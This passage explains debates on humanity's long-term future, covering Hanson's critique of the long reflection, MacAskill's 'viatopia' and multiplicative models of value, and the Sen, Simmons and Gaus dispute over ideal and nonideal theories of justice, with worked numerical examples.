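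Hanson objects that irreversible change usually comes from many small decisions rather than a few big ones. Over decades, changes in work, families and technology add up to a society that nobody could easily turn back. To prevent this for centuries, a global authority would need far more control over daily life than it would to prevent a nuclear war. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group that liked the arrangement could also keep it going forever, and it would become society's final state without anyone having argued for it.

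A society that stopped growing might think less well, too. Engineers and businesses have to correct many of their mistakes because bridges fall down and customers leave. With less of this pressure, people might adopt moral ideas because they are popular or useful in political disputes. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are already bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. On this view, they need to correct their own flaws before they can rely on the results of their reflection.

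Society could postpone a few decisions, such as who may claim other star systems, and continue to develop medicine and energy while it reflects. This would require much less control than delaying all other progress until the reflection is finished, but people would have to agree on which decisions are too important to make now, and that already involves a view of what could go wrong.

### Aiming for a good intermediate state

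MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. *Viatopia* (2026), his essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines the term as a stage at which society is on track for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He argues that a society can put itself in a good position before it knows where it wants to go, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still benefit from a good education.

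The proposal draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep a wide range of futures possible and help people examine their values. It would need decision-making processes in which better arguments tend to win, and enough stability to protect those processes.

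MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians describe a perfect society and try to build it, but later generations have found many supposed utopias appalling. Others prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many large problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't help a government decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to improve safety and coordination.

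A list of primary goods doesn't fully answer that question either, because both policies promote something on the list. Suppose faster AI development would double material wealth within 20 years but raise the risk of a permanent catastrophe from 1 percent to 3 percent. Someone who discounts heavily, or who expects the future to be short, may accept the extra risk. Someone who counts a billion future years equally would need a very large benefit to accept it. The planner has to decide how to weigh wealth soon against safety later, even without naming what the wealth will eventually be used for.

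Keeping futures open involves similar judgements. Nobody can preserve every possible future, since even banning slavery closes off futures with slavery in them. The number of futures a policy preserves also depends on which differences matter, as in the garden example, where each number of sheep counted as a separate goal. MacAskill's definition avoids some of these judgements by referring to near-best futures, but judging whether a society is on track for one requires at least a partial view of what makes a future good.

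How detailed that view has to be depends on how easily an almost-good future can go wrong. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers whether an excellent future is fragile and whether its value is a product of several factors. If ten factors multiply and society achieves 90 percent of what is possible on each, it gets only 35 percent of the best result. If it does equally well on nine but gets the tenth completely wrong, perhaps by mistreating a new kind of mind, it gets nothing. If the factors were added with equal weight instead, society would get 90 percent in the first case and 81 percent in the second. The closer the factors come to multiplying rather than adding, the less wealth and knowledge can make up for choosing the wrong values.

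### Ranking next steps without an ideal

Political philosophers have had a related dispute about justice. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen argues that people can judge one policy more just than another without describing a perfectly just society. They can likewise compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Knowing the ideal might not help much, because two societies can fall short of it in different ways, and it may not be clear which is closer.

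John Simmons replied in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that a reform also affects which later reforms are possible. A country that climbs the higher of two nearby hills may be unable to reach the highest mountain from there. Simmons held that people can't fully judge a reform until they know whether it helps or hinders progress towards the ideal.

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus accepted that the route to an ideal society matters but doubted that anyone can see far enough ahead to choose one reliably. People know most about societies similar to their own, and the ideal may be very different. They may therefore have to choose between a local improvement they can be fairly sure of and a distant ideal they may have misunderstood. Gaus favoured an open society in which groups with different ideals can explore and learn from one another.

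Suppose a country can choose between two reforms, and each rules out the other permanently. The first brings a level of justice worth 7 a year. The second brings 6 a year for the next 100 years, and then has a probability p of raising the level to 10 and otherwise leaves it at 6. Sen's comparison of the immediate results favours the first reform, while Simmons would want to know where the second leads. With discount factor γ, the second is better only if

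pγ¹⁰⁰ > 1/4.

If the country cares only about the long-run average, the second reform needs a 25 percent chance of success. At γ = 0.99 per year it needs a 68 percent chance, and at γ = 0.98 even certain success wouldn't be enough. Gaus's doubts about distant ideals are reasons to assume a low chance of success (p), which can favour the first reform even for a very patient country.

Sen's method works best for reversible choices whose main effects arrive soon, such as how to run a vaccination programme or whether to lower a speed limit. If a better route appears later, a country can still take it. Simmons's objection is strongest when a choice determines which later choices are possible, as when a country writes a constitution that is very hard to amend or several countries divide up rights to settle space. Sen could still consider those later effects, since comparing two routes doesn't require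 knowing the best possible one.

Gaus's approach is most useful when the ideal is uncertain and moving towards it would require a definite sacrifice now. It also applies to viatopia, because people may misjudge which intermediate societies lead to good futures. They can reduce that risk by trying different institutions in different places, as long as a failed experiment in one place doesn't remove everyone else's options. People releasing an engineered organism that spreads across borders, for example, would have to consider its distant effects before the first trial.
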